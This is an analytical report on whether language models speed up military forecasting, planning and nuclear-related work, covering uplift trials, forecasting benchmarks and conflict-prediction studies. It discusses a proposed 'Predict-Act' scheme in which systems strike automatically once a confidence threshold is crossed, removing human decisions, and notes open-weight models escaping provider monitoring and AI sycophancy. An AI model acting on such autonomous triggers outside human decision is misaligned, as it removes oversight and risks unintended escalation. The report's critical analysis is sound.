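# Could openly available language models speed up predictive warfare and nuclear-related capabilities?

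## What do the claims say, and what would count as acceleration?

A language model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text, code or plans in response to a prompt. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Since its success in 2023, commanders, military writers and software vendors have claimed that language models can forecast an opponent's actions, test battle plans in seconds and speed up decisions in war. Some of these claims extend to nuclear war. Anyone can download some of the most capable models, so if the claims hold, the benefits may reach well beyond the states and companies that build the technology.

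### How the models work, and what "open" means

*Large Language Models and International Security*, Puscas's primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes two stages in building a model. In pre-training, the developer breaks a vast body of text, most of it from public internet archives, into tokens (words, parts of words, or punctuation marks), and the model learns to estimate which token is likely to come next. For example, after the words "United Nations is an", it should give a high probability to "international organization".

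A model at this stage is often unfit for use because its output may be false or may reproduce hateful material from the training data. The developer therefore fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples to adapt it to a task. Often, human raters rank the model's answers, a separate model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer uses its scores to train the original model. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

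Training sets the model's parameters, a very long list of numbers. Users can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor them. They can also fine-tune it further for their own purposes. Users can access a closed model only through its provider, who can refuse requests, monitor what people ask or cut them off. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases open-weight models, while Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, is closed.

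Distillation somewhat weakens the distinction between open and closed models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* defines it as training one model on the outputs of another, and notes reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories distilled their models from American ones. Even if a provider keeps its model's parameters secret, others can reproduce some of the model's abilities by training on its answers.

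### Two broad phrases, six different tasks

"Predictive warfare" here means acting before an opponent does, based on forecasts of events, the opponent's moves or a plan's results. Making each kind of forecast is a separate task, and evidence for one does not count as evidence for the others.

Forecasting events means estimating how likely something, such as an invasion, a coup or a missile launch, is to happen by a given date. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) lists predicting events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine among the CIA's uses of generative AI. Forecasting is the easiest of the three to check, because one can put many questions to a model, wait, and compare its probabilities with what happened.

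Anticipating an opponent's moves is harder, because the opponent watches, adapts and lies. A model that predicts an enemy's moves well may do badly once the enemy knows the model is in use. Cronin, writing for the Hudson Institute, discusses a December 2023 paper in which researchers at an engineering university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) describe experiments in using commercial language models to outwit opposing militaries.

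The third task is comparing courses of action, the candidate plans that a military staff weighs against each other. The often repeated claim of 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds is about this task. Such comparisons are hard to check because a war happens once and nobody learns how the rejected plans would have gone. A comparison can be no better than the simulation it relies on, however many times the computer runs that simulation.

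"Nuclear-related capabilities" also covers several activities, including building a weapon, planning and warning, and making decisions in a crisis. Building a weapon is largely physical work. It requires fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) and tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can hardly pass on in writing. In planning and warning, states that already have weapons must interpret sensor data, judge whether an attack is under way and prepare their forces. In a crisis, leaders must decide under pressure whether to raise an alert, make a threat or fire.

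Information flows from warning into crisis decisions, so the boundary between them is easy to cross without noticing. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in and around the nuclear command system may give leaders false confidence in what they are told. It counts language models among the seemingly unrelated applications that deserve scrutiny. Even if a state keeps every model away from the launch decision, its leaders may still base that decision on a summary that a model wrote.

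### The case for speed

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video message that AI tools sift "vast amounts of data in seconds" and allow "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (quoted in The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*). The claim about sifting data is plausible, and the speed is easy to measure. Judging whether the decisions were also smarter requires a comparison with decisions made without the tools, which a commander's wartime video message is unlikely to provide.

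Chinese military writers have set out the longest version of the claim. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) surveyed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory printed in 2023 by *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper. Of these, 132 dealt with military uses of AI, including 40 on decision-making, in which many writers expected AI to help commanders decide faster. Some expected AI's role to grow in stages. At first, a commander would ask a language model about similar wars in the past. Later, models would use the commander's guidance to draft reconnaissance plans, firing plans and whole operational plans. Eventually, AI would dominate battlefield decisions and infer the enemy's intentions from a changing situation.

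The evidence these writers gave is too weak to support their prediction. They pointed to high scores on the US bar exam and in a biology olympiad, and to AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself. War lacks the answer key of an exam and the fixed rules and full information of those board games. The articles also date from ChatGPT's first year, but the expectation persists. McFaul and Bresnick reported in April 2026 that many Chinese strategists still count on AI for faster and better decisions, and PLA units have issued tenders for systems built on DeepSeek and other models.

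Vendors make the strongest claims, and they have products to sell. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post for the US company Scale AI, Tadross and Jonker (2026) dismiss earlier language models as "clever junior staffers". They promise teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) that will run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action. Much of the post is in the future tense. According to The New Republic, the retired US general Stanley McChrystal wrote that Rhombus, a firm he advises, had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the US national security apparatus did. One correct prediction is weak evidence of skill, because it doesn't show how many wars the same system predicted that never happened.

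#### From observe-orient-decide-act to "Predict-Act"

*Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026), published on 27 August, makes the most developed argument about where this leads. White is deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College and writes in his own name. He starts from the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, which the strategist John Boyd used to teach two generations of American officers how to think about advantage. White argues that technology is flattening the loop into a straight line.

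The flattening starts when software that fuses sensor data merges observing and orienting into one act of recognition, as when the F-35 fighter projects a single combined picture onto the pilot's visor. Anticipation then replaces recognition, as the software maps several possible futures so that a force can prepare for them. At the highest speeds, deciding becomes the bottleneck and is removed too. The system calculates a single outcome, gives it a confidence score, and acts by itself once the score crosses a preset threshold. Humans set the conditions under which the system acts, but they no longer decide whether to act. Weather models have long produced confidence scores, as White points out, but the automatic trigger is new.

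Boyd's commander won by getting through the loop faster than the enemy, whereas a commander with a Predict-Act system wins by forecasting the enemy's move with enough confidence to strike first. The forecast may come without any explanation of why the enemy would make that move.

White holds that the last stage has already arrived in a few limited systems: the Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome air defences, and drones in Ukraine that complete an attack by themselves when jammed. These systems predict where a moving object will be moments from now, which is mostly a matter of physics, with constant feedback from sensors. Predicting what an enemy general will order next week is a different sort of problem. White says that predictive software increasingly generates courses of action with explicit confidence levels, but he gives no example, and he names no language model anywhere in the essay. The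 essay therefore documents automatic reaction in tactical systems, while extending such automation to strategy remains a forecast.

White recommends the change with reservations. He warns that an enemy could feed false signals to such a system, and that a model trained on past wars cannot anticipate an unprecedented event. His worst case is modelled on the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading algorithms erased roughly a trillion dollars of market value in minutes. Between nuclear-armed states, one side's mistaken prediction could trigger an automatic move, which could trigger the other side's automatic reply before any leader knew of a crisis. He wants commanders to require near-certainty in ambiguous crises, accept lower confidence in fast defensive fights, and make restraint the default response to uncertainty. A reader objects in a reply beneath the essay that a confidence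 score depends on training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people chose months or years earlier. If those choices make the score wrong, a high threshold gives little protection.

### The case against: fluency without judgement

Sceptics answer that a language model produces fluent text, and that fluency is easy to mistake for judgement. In 2024, *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* described proponents who hoped for a "virtual Clausewitz", after the Prussian theorist of war, and opponents who expected dangerous hallucinations, or false output stated with confidence. The paper takes a middle position, finding models best suited to supporting roles. It adds that even a simple task such as summarising reports could end in catastrophe if a false summary reached a senior commander.

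Later critics pay more attention to the people using the systems. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, considers fabricated outputs and opaque reasoning alongside stress and short deadlines, which make decisions less reliable even without AI. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, fear that officers who defer to the machine, a habit known as automation bias, will gradually stop practising the judgement they need to catch its mistakes. They also fear that if everyone consults similar models, nobody will be left who sees the situation differently.

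China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), whose writers hope for most from AI command, also publishes some of the sharpest warnings about it. Some of the *PLA Daily* writers in Takagi's survey objected that ChatGPT gives only random answers on military matters outside its training data, and that battlefield data are incomplete, unlabelled and full of deception. On New Year's Eve 2024, the newspaper insisted that AI should guide commanders and not replace them, according to the Indian magazine The Week (2025). In June 2026, it called AI sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a "severe threat", according to Liu in the *South China Morning Post*.

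The sceptics' case also has gaps. The fact that a model learns by predicting the next token does not prove that its output is bad. The 2024 paper cites research in which several models summarised news articles about as well as human writers. Mackiewicz's SWOT analysis (strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats) sorts the risks but does not measure how often they occur. Both camps make claims about how often the model is right and how often a person notices when it is wrong, which only tests can settle.

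### Uplift, and how to measure it

Uplift is how much better or faster someone does a task with a model than with the best tools they would otherwise have. If a planner finishes a task in an hour with a model, we can't tell how much time the model saved without knowing how long the same planner would take with existing software, a search engine and a competent colleague.

Biology offers a rare example of a proper measurement. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless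 materials, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Only 4 of 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of 76 with the internet only (6.6%) finished the three tasks at the core of the sequence. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models considerably hindering or helping participants. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

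Other measures leaned towards the models:

| Measure | With models | Internet only | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence completed | 5.2% | 6.6% | ratio 0.79; no significant difference |
| Cell culture completed | 68.8% | 55.3% | ratio 1.25; P = 0.059 |
| Time to succeed at cell culture | about six days sooner | – | P = 0.02 |
| Success at a typical task, pooled after the fact | – | – | about 1.4-fold; 95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

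The participants with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The models most likely provided a modest benefit and are unlikely to have provided a very large one.

These numbers are useful because the study had a control group. More than two thirds of the novices with models learned to culture cells, but so did more than half of those who used search engines and videos instead. Without that comparison, an evaluator might have credited the models with the first group's success. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model. Participants' impressions were also unreliable. Over the eight weeks, people without models grew more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models grew less impressed by them. A commander's enthusiasm for a new tool, or an opponent's fear of it, should be treated with the same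 caution.

Any measure of speed also needs a measure of quality. Participants with models submitted their first requests for laboratory materials sooner than those without, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. For a military staff, acceleration would therefore mean producing an equally good plan or forecast in less time, or a better one in the same time, with time spent checking the output included in the total.

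The trial is a limited guide to the present. Its models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate because both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Nuclear weapons work also depends on hands-on skill, so the comparison is useful, but the trial cannot be used to put a number on nuclear work, which has the separate obstacle of obtaining fissile material.

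### Three questions that people run together

Hong and colleagues asked whether a language model helps novices with biology tasks at all. People arguing about military AI often treat an answer to that question as an answer to two others.

One question is whether an open-weight model helps as much as a closed one. The biology trial did not test this. Its models were all closed, and they ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen out dangerous requests and answers. To measure what open release adds, a researcher would have to compare people using a downloaded model with people using a closed model under its normal restrictions. The answer may depend on the user. An army with a contract for a closed model gains little from open release, but an open model may be the only option for someone whom every provider turns away.

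Help from a language model may not change a military outcome. A staff that halves its planning time gains little if the fuel still takes three days to arrive, and the enemy may be using similar tools. In a RAND report summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Zachary Burdette and colleagues describe research on how AI will change warfighting as being at an early stage. They expect AI to make forces easier to find, but also expect better hiding and deception to offset part of the gain. Takagi draws a similar lesson from air power. In the 1920s the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and his followers believed that bombers alone could break an enemy's will. The bombers worked, but defenders built radar and anti-aircraft guns, and no country surrendered in the Second World War because of strategic bombing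 alone.

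## Can language models forecast conflict and an opponent's moves?

Researchers used computers to forecast wars long before ChatGPT appeared. Their statistical models are cheap to run and don't use a language model, so they are the natural baseline for measuring how much a language model adds.

### Forecasting without a language model

The Violence Early Warning System (ViEWS), a project of researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, predicts how many people will die in armed conflict in each country each month. For Africa and the Middle East, it also predicts deaths for map squares about 55 km wide near the equator. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which 13 teams submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began. The organisers supplied records from 1990 onwards, with about 100 variables for countries and about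 100 for map squares.

Violence is rare in these records, with no deaths in 87% of the monthly entries for countries and 99% of those for map squares. In an earlier contest, most models did worse than a rule that always predicted no change in the number of deaths. Even very sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in peaceful places, where a warning is most valuable. Some models in the later contest extrapolate from a country's recent death toll, so they cannot predict an outbreak.

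Hegre and colleagues therefore asked for a spread of possible outcomes instead of a single number. A 1% chance of 120 deaths, and otherwise none, averages 1.2 deaths. A forecast of "1.2 deaths" would hide the risk of a massacre, which an aid agency or foreign ministry would want to know about.

The US military built a system for the narrower purpose of predicting insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Raven Sentry, which dates from 2019, was meant to help the Afghan army keep watch after foreign troops left. According to the British magazine UnHerd, it combined social media messages, news stories, weather reports and significant anniversaries, and issued a warning when activity looked unusual. Reports of a political gathering, for example, would raise the estimated risk because insurgents might attack it. In the summer of 2020, the system warned that the Taliban might strike particular places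 in Jalalabad between 1 and 12 July and kill 41 people.

UnHerd reports that Raven Sentry "apparently proved successful" in Jalalabad and helped to stop several other attacks. The details are classified, and the article gives no accuracy rate and no count of missed attacks or false alarms. It mentions a "confidence interval" of 95% for the predicted death toll of 41 but gives no range. Accuracy would be hard to judge even with complete records, because if Afghan forces reinforced a town after a warning and no attack followed, the warning might have prevented the attack or the Taliban might never have planned one. The programme ended when the Afghan government fell in 2021.

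### Why most warnings of rare events are false

An accuracy rate would not be enough to judge such a system anyway. Suppose an army watches 100 districts for ten weeks, or 1,000 district-weeks, and insurgents attack in 10 of them. A system that catches 80% of the attacks and raises a false alarm in 5% of the 990 quiet district-weeks would give the army about 58 warnings, 8 of them correct and about 50 false.

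A vendor could truthfully advertise that this system is right in about 95% of district-weeks, but a system that never issued a warning would be right in 99%. To make half of the warnings true while catching the same share of attacks, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8%. If attacks were ten times rarer, at one per 1,000 district-weeks, only about one warning in 63 would be true.

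Whether the system is still useful depends on how an army responds to its warnings. An army might be willing to send extra patrols 58 times to meet 8 attacks. But if each warning triggered an automatic strike, as in the Predict-Act scheme White describes, about 50 of the 58 strikes would be launched when no attack was coming.

### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model can forecast from a question written in plain words, such as whether two governments will sign a ceasefire by 1 March. The model's training text ends at a certain date, so forecasting software first searches for recent news. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held a tournament for automated forecasters in early 2026. The winner uses several news and web search services at once and also reads the web pages that will settle each question.

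The model then reasons about what the search found. Metaculus has published the prompt that its own bots use. It contains the question, the exact rules for deciding the answer, a news summary and today's date. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

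Many systems repeat this process, or put the question to several models, and take the average or median answer, which partly cancels out the errors of separate runs. Metaculus compared its bots with a team of professional forecasters, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals did better. The best single bot scored −4.51, while teams of the best two to ten bots scored about −2. Much larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

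The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A low Brier score can mislead when events are rare. In the example of the 1,000 district-weeks, a forecast of 1% for every district in every week would score 0.0099, which looks very good even though the forecast doesn't distinguish dangerous weeks from quiet ones. To be useful, a forecaster has to score lower than it would by always giving the base rate. That score equals the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate.

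### Models against expert forecasters

Language models were poor forecasters in 2023. *Foresight Arena* (2026) summarises research from that year in which GPT-4's forecasts were not significantly more accurate than answering 50% to every question. A year later, researchers found that the combined forecasts of twelve models were about as accurate as those of a crowd of 925 people over a three-month tournament. On the test series ForecastBench, leading models of that time reached a Brier score, where lower is better, of about 0.122 when they could see crowd forecasts. The general public scored about 0.121, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, scored 0.096.

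ForecastBench's questions are about events that have not happened yet. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, some come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and software generates the others from databases of share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict. The scores, which are adjusted for question difficulty, now use a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

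In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced that several systems could no longer be told apart from superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from the company Cassi AI first, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind also at the superforecasters' level. Cassi's software splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each and combines forecasts from several models. On market questions, it was the first AI system to rank above the median of the superforecasters' individual forecasts. The institute warns that the confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the results support parity better than superiority.

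The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the models, so the institute compares the two using a statistical adjustment that it admits is getting less reliable. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure, while AI developers now know what kinds of question to expect. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

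Entrants also receive the current market price with each market question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that 442 of them had done worse than that price by 11 August. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for testing 527 forecasters, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A staff officer predicting an enemy brigade's next move has no such price to start from.

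Between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten leading bots answered the same 99 questions on Metaculus, on topics from company news to geopolitics. The table combines the Metaculus result with earlier ones listed in the review *AI forecasting in 2026*.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
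| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The latest gap is small enough to be due to chance. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. The professionals also did better than the bot team on 64% of the questions, but the bot team's wins were by larger margins.

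On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest covers only about four months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts over several years. A forecaster who works with one of the start-ups writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such wins are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head matches.

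The gain in speed is easier to establish. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If the accuracy is roughly equal, this meets the definition of acceleration for the kind of questions used in these contests.

#### Open-weight models in the rankings

Metaculus also ran 65 bots with the same prompt but different underlying models, which allows a comparison of open-weight and closed models. Each bot's score is relative to the other bots. GPT-5.1, a closed model from OpenAI, came first with 11.32. The open-weight DeepSeek 3.2 came fifth with 7.22, ahead of several closed models, and an earlier DeepSeek model came twelfth with 5.89. The confidence intervals for GPT-5.1 (7.18 to 15.45) and DeepSeek 3.2 (3.84 to 10.60) overlap, so the size of the gap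 between them is uncertain.

The same comparison isn't possible for the leading ForecastBench entries, because they combine several models with the entrants' own search software. Much of that software would work equally well with a downloaded model. The Metaculus figures suggest that a user limited to open-weight models loses some accuracy, but far less than the bots as a group gained between mid-2025 and early 2026.

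### Tests on conflict itself

A forecasting test is fair only if the forecaster has no access to the answers. A language model with training data up to mid-2024 may "predict" a 2023 offensive by drawing on reports of it in that data, a problem researchers call leakage. Leakage can also occur when software searching for evidence on an old question finds an article written after the event. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid it by using questions about future events. Several papers that claim models beat superforecasters used questions with known answers, so *AI forecasting in 2026* treats their results as inconclusive. The same caution applies to a vendor's claim that its system predicted a past war, unless someone recorded the forecast before the war began.

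Leakage is a concern in the main studies of armed conflict. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested the closed GPT-4 and the open-weight LLaMA-2 on countries in the Horn of Africa and the Middle East, month by month from 2020 to 2024. The models predicted whether violence in the next month would escalate, decline, remain stable or be absent, and estimated the number of deaths. In one experiment, they relied only on what they had learned in training. In the other, they also received a summary of three months of news, measures of its tone and 12 weeks of death counts.

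For Sudan, GPT-4 chose the right label in 75% of months without the news, but its scores were identical to those from giving the most common label every month. With the news, its accuracy fell to 73%, although it became better at recognising the less common labels. LLaMA-2's accuracy fell from 39% to 25%. For Somalia, adding the news lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 17% to 14% and raised LLaMA-2's from 5% to 41%. With about 59 months per country, these changes may be partly chance. GPT-4's estimates of monthly deaths in Sudan were wrong by more than 500 on average in both experiments. The models' training data may have covered some of these months, which would have inflated their results, and the paper does not list this among its limitations.

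Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, compared language models with a statistical baseline. The task was to predict whether deaths in a country over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. Deaths exceeded that threshold in 132 of the 660 test cases, which covered 22 countries. Nemkova scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that were right) and recall (the share of escalations caught) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

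| Forecaster | Information received | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | none | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | eleven measures of recent violence, without the country's name | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (open-weight) | country and dates | 0.374 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | country, dates and three monthly counts of violent events | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | country and dates | 0.333 |
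| GPT-4o | country, dates and three monthly counts of violent events | 0.168 |

The simple model did best, and Llama, the open-weight model, did better than GPT-4o, the closed one. Llama's score doesn't show that it answered yes in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least news coverage for their level of violence. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage, and so missed the escalation in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the language models sort countries into violent and peaceful ones instead of forecasting.

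That conclusion fits the answers, but the comparison was uneven. A model given only a country's name and a date cannot tell a calm month from a dangerous one unless it has memorized the events. The extra counts did not make the comparison even, because they covered an earlier period than the regression's data and gave the number of violent events, while the question was about deaths. Nemkova acknowledges that richer evidence might help, and that the models' training text may overlap with the test period.

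In a follow-up study, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B much more evidence: 60 days of conflict statistics, economic indicators and the predictions of two statistical models. They asked it to forecast the next two weeks in 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Having the model identify the source of its uncertainty and take a step suited to it, such as comparing conflicting sources one by one, raised F1 from 0.278 to 0.379 and the share of escalations caught from 39% to 68%.

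The gain looks smaller when compared with simple baselines. Deaths escalated in 21% of the cases, so always answering yes would have scored an F1 of about 0.347, higher than the model's score without the review. At its best, about a quarter of the model's warnings were right. Its Brier score was 0.166 with or without the review, the same as a forecaster would have scored by giving 21% every time (0.21 × 0.79). The review made the model more likely to warn of escalation, but its probabilities were still no more informative than the base rate.

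These studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so none compares a leading 2026 forecasting system with a statistical conflict model on the same questions. ForecastBench includes questions from a conflict database, but its score for them also covers questions about economic data and share prices. The tournament results make it plausible that current systems would do much better on conflict than Llama-3.3 or GPT-4o did, but none of these sources includes a test of this.

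### Predicting a particular opponent

A commander usually wants a conditional forecast, such as what the other side will do if a brigade moves to the border. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, and that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the post expected gradual improvement, but thought that models were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

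The December 2023 PLA-linked paper that Cronin discusses for the Hudson Institute concerns this kind of prediction. It appeared in the Chinese journal *Command Control & Simulation* and describes experiments by the Strategic Support Force, a command the PLA had set up to bring new technology into its operations. In discussing the paper, Cronin names two commercial models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, and calls them an early phase that hardly promises victory.

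His account gives no success rate and doesn't compare the model with officers who play the enemy in exercises, so it shows that people linked to the PLA were interested in the method, but not that it worked. A model can also play a believable enemy in training without being able to predict what a real one would do. To test prediction, researchers would need to have the model forecast real commanders' decisions that it could not have read about, then compare its forecasts with those of people who know the commanders well.

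Cronin worries more about false confidence, which can arise even if the model predicts poorly. Deterrence depends on an opponent taking threats seriously. If Chinese planners trust a model's prediction of what the United States will do, they may dismiss a genuine American warning as a bluff.

In *The hyperwar is here*, an article in *Business Standard*'s defence magazine, Khan and Kumar (2026) claim that American and Israeli intelligence used "predictive intelligence" in the war with Iran to locate the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, before his assassination on 28 February 2026. They say the agencies combined hacked surveillance feeds, communications data and pattern-of-life analysis, which involves recording a person's movements and contacts over a long period to work out their routine and infer where they will be.

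Khan and Kumar name no language model in their account of the operation. A model could have helped translate or summarise intercepted conversations, and they report that Israel has used Microsoft's cloud service for transcription, translation and access to OpenAI's models. These uses would support the analysts, but the article does not connect them to the killing of Khamenei. It also describes Israel's long reliance on recruited informants in Iran, so an outsider cannot tell how much any computer prediction contributed.

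Predicting where a person will be from their routine is also easier than predicting what they will decide. Most people sleep, travel and meet others in regular patterns, and a camera soon shows whether the prediction was right. An analyst who knew Khamenei's habits could have predicted where he would be on a Saturday morning without knowing whether he would order an attack.

### Rare wars, thin data and deception

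*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, April 2025) concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. It drew on interviews with officials, academics and companies in the United States and Britain. Later results weaken some of the reasons for that conclusion more than others.

One reason is that wars are rare. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, but coups and invasions have few close precedents. Balakrishnan and colleagues would like data on tens of thousands of conflicts and crises, while most collections hold hundreds at best. The recent tournaments suggest that this shortage matters less for language models than for purely statistical ones, since the leading systems now forecast many one-off events about as well as experts. Rarity is still a serious obstacle to checking their forecasts. Metaculus needed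 99 questions to reach a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, and there are fewer recent invasions than that to test a model on.

Scarce news coverage also affects the two methods differently. Nemkova found 0.29 English-language news articles per recorded conflict event for Myanmar and 63.9 for Israel. Language models learn largely from such text, which may explain why Llama gave the same answer for every neglected country, but Nemkova could not inspect its training data to check. The logistic regression, which used only figures on recent violence, did about equally well in neglected and heavily covered countries. An army operating in a place with little news coverage may therefore get more from a good count of incidents than from a language model.

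The tournaments address deception less than any other objection. An enemy general has every reason to mislead a system that is trying to predict him, unlike oil traders, who don't move the price of crude to fool a forecasting bot. If the system searches public news, he can plant false stories there. Balakrishnan and colleagues list people with deceptive intentions among the hardest to model, and hidden or corrupted data among the main technical problems. Opponents also change their habits. According to Khan and Kumar, Iranian officials have reportedly had to give up routine use of mobile phones and the internet to escape surveillance, which removes some of the data that pattern-of-life analysis needs.

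Some triggers of conflict are probably impossible to predict. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of the fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring, a man no intelligence service had reason to watch. They expect AI to be more useful for tracking the conditions that make a country volatile and for working out the possible consequences in the hours after an event.

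## Do language models speed up military planning and intelligence work?

A forecast is only one input to a military plan. The officers on a planning staff must also gather information, decide what the mission requires, devise and test several plans, and write orders for subordinate units. US Army doctrine divides this work into seven steps and limits a headquarters to a third of the available time, so that subordinate units can plan too. A division with 72 hours before an attack should issue its order within 24 hours. If a language model saved the staff eight of those hours, its brigades could use them for reconnaissance and rehearsal, even if the attack started no earlier.

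### The planning cycle, step by step

The staff first gathers reports from patrols, drones, intercepted communications and allies. Language models probably save the most time here, by translating, sorting and summarising these reports. An officer who reads 250 words a minute needs more than 13 hours to read 500 reports of 400 words each, while a model can summarise them in minutes. Fortune (2024) reported that US intelligence agencies believed growing volumes of sensor data would overwhelm them without AI, although officials knew that the technology was young and brittle. CSET's *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025), a notice from a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that by April 2025 the US military was increasingly using chatbot-style tools for intelligence analysis during deployments.

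Checking the summary uses up some of the time saved. Rereading a random tenth of the 500 reports takes the officer 80 minutes, and if the model left out the one report that matters, the check has a 90% chance of missing it. A model also can't shorten the wait for a patrol to return or for clouds to clear below a satellite.

The staff then frames the problem by working out what the mission requires and what the enemy may be trying to do. In an early example on the website Lawfare, ChatGPT analysed Russia's options in Ukraine. It produced three hypotheses: Russia would use nuclear weapons, fight with conventional forces only, or use its nuclear weapons purely for bargaining. It then made a table marking whether each piece of evidence was consistent with each hypothesis, and rated bargaining most likely. Lawfare compared the result to a first draft by an entry-level analyst.

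A model can fill in such a table quickly, but the table is useful only if the evidence is more likely under some hypotheses than others. A Russian nuclear threat, for example, could be a bluff or reflect a real intention to fire. If the threat is equally likely in either case, it should not change the analyst's estimate of which is true. Ten rows of such evidence would make the table look thorough but add no information. Newer models write better drafts than early ChatGPT did, but an analyst still has to judge whether a source is lying.

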